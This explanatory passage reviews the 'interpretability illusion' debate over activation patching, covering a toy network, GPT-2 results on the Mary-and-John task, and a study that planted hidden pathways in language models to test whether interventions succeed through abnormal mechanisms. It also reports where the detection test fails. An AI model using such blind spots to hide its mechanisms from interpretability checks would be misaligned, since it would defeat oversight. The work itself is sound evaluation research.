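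Suppose a researcher takes a run with an input of 1 and patches in the value from a run with an input of 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The signal reaches the output through $h_2$, which is inactive in every normal run, even though the patch appears to show where the network stores its input. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not change the output.

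Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the other order. Patching along it reduced the margin for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased the margin by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, reducing the margin by 141% before and 128% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

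In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, also fails the check. When the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output is removed, the same patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This objection depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues left the remaining part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again, but the patch along the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. With only one output, everything that affects the output lies along a single direction, so the check gives the same result for both. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden values makes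 the directions swap roles.

The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore more important. Wu and colleagues stress that patching the feed-forward direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, and they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a large shift in the logit margin between the two names matters even if few answers change. On an average margin of 3.5, a reduction of 46.7% would lower the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This effect is real, but the failure of the whole-layer patch is a good reason to doubt that the model normally uses this direction. It isn't proof, since a layer could contain two genuine effects that normally cancel.

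To create cases with a known answer, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts but could activate during an intervention. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

The distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbours did not identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this distance had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did. Methods that train a direction to produce the desired answer were especially prone to working through planted pathways. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of these methods' successes on the same task relied mostly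 on it.

After the edit, Liu and Chen's better test restricts each later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's decision survives. For pathways that pushed neurons out of range, the test identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00.

The test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions in models without planted pathways, except in Qwen2.5-7B, where it flagged about 30% of the successes on one grammar task when the researchers barred the search from the direction it would normally find. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but the test can also miss them. When a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the test caught at most 2.6% of the false successes at the same threshold.
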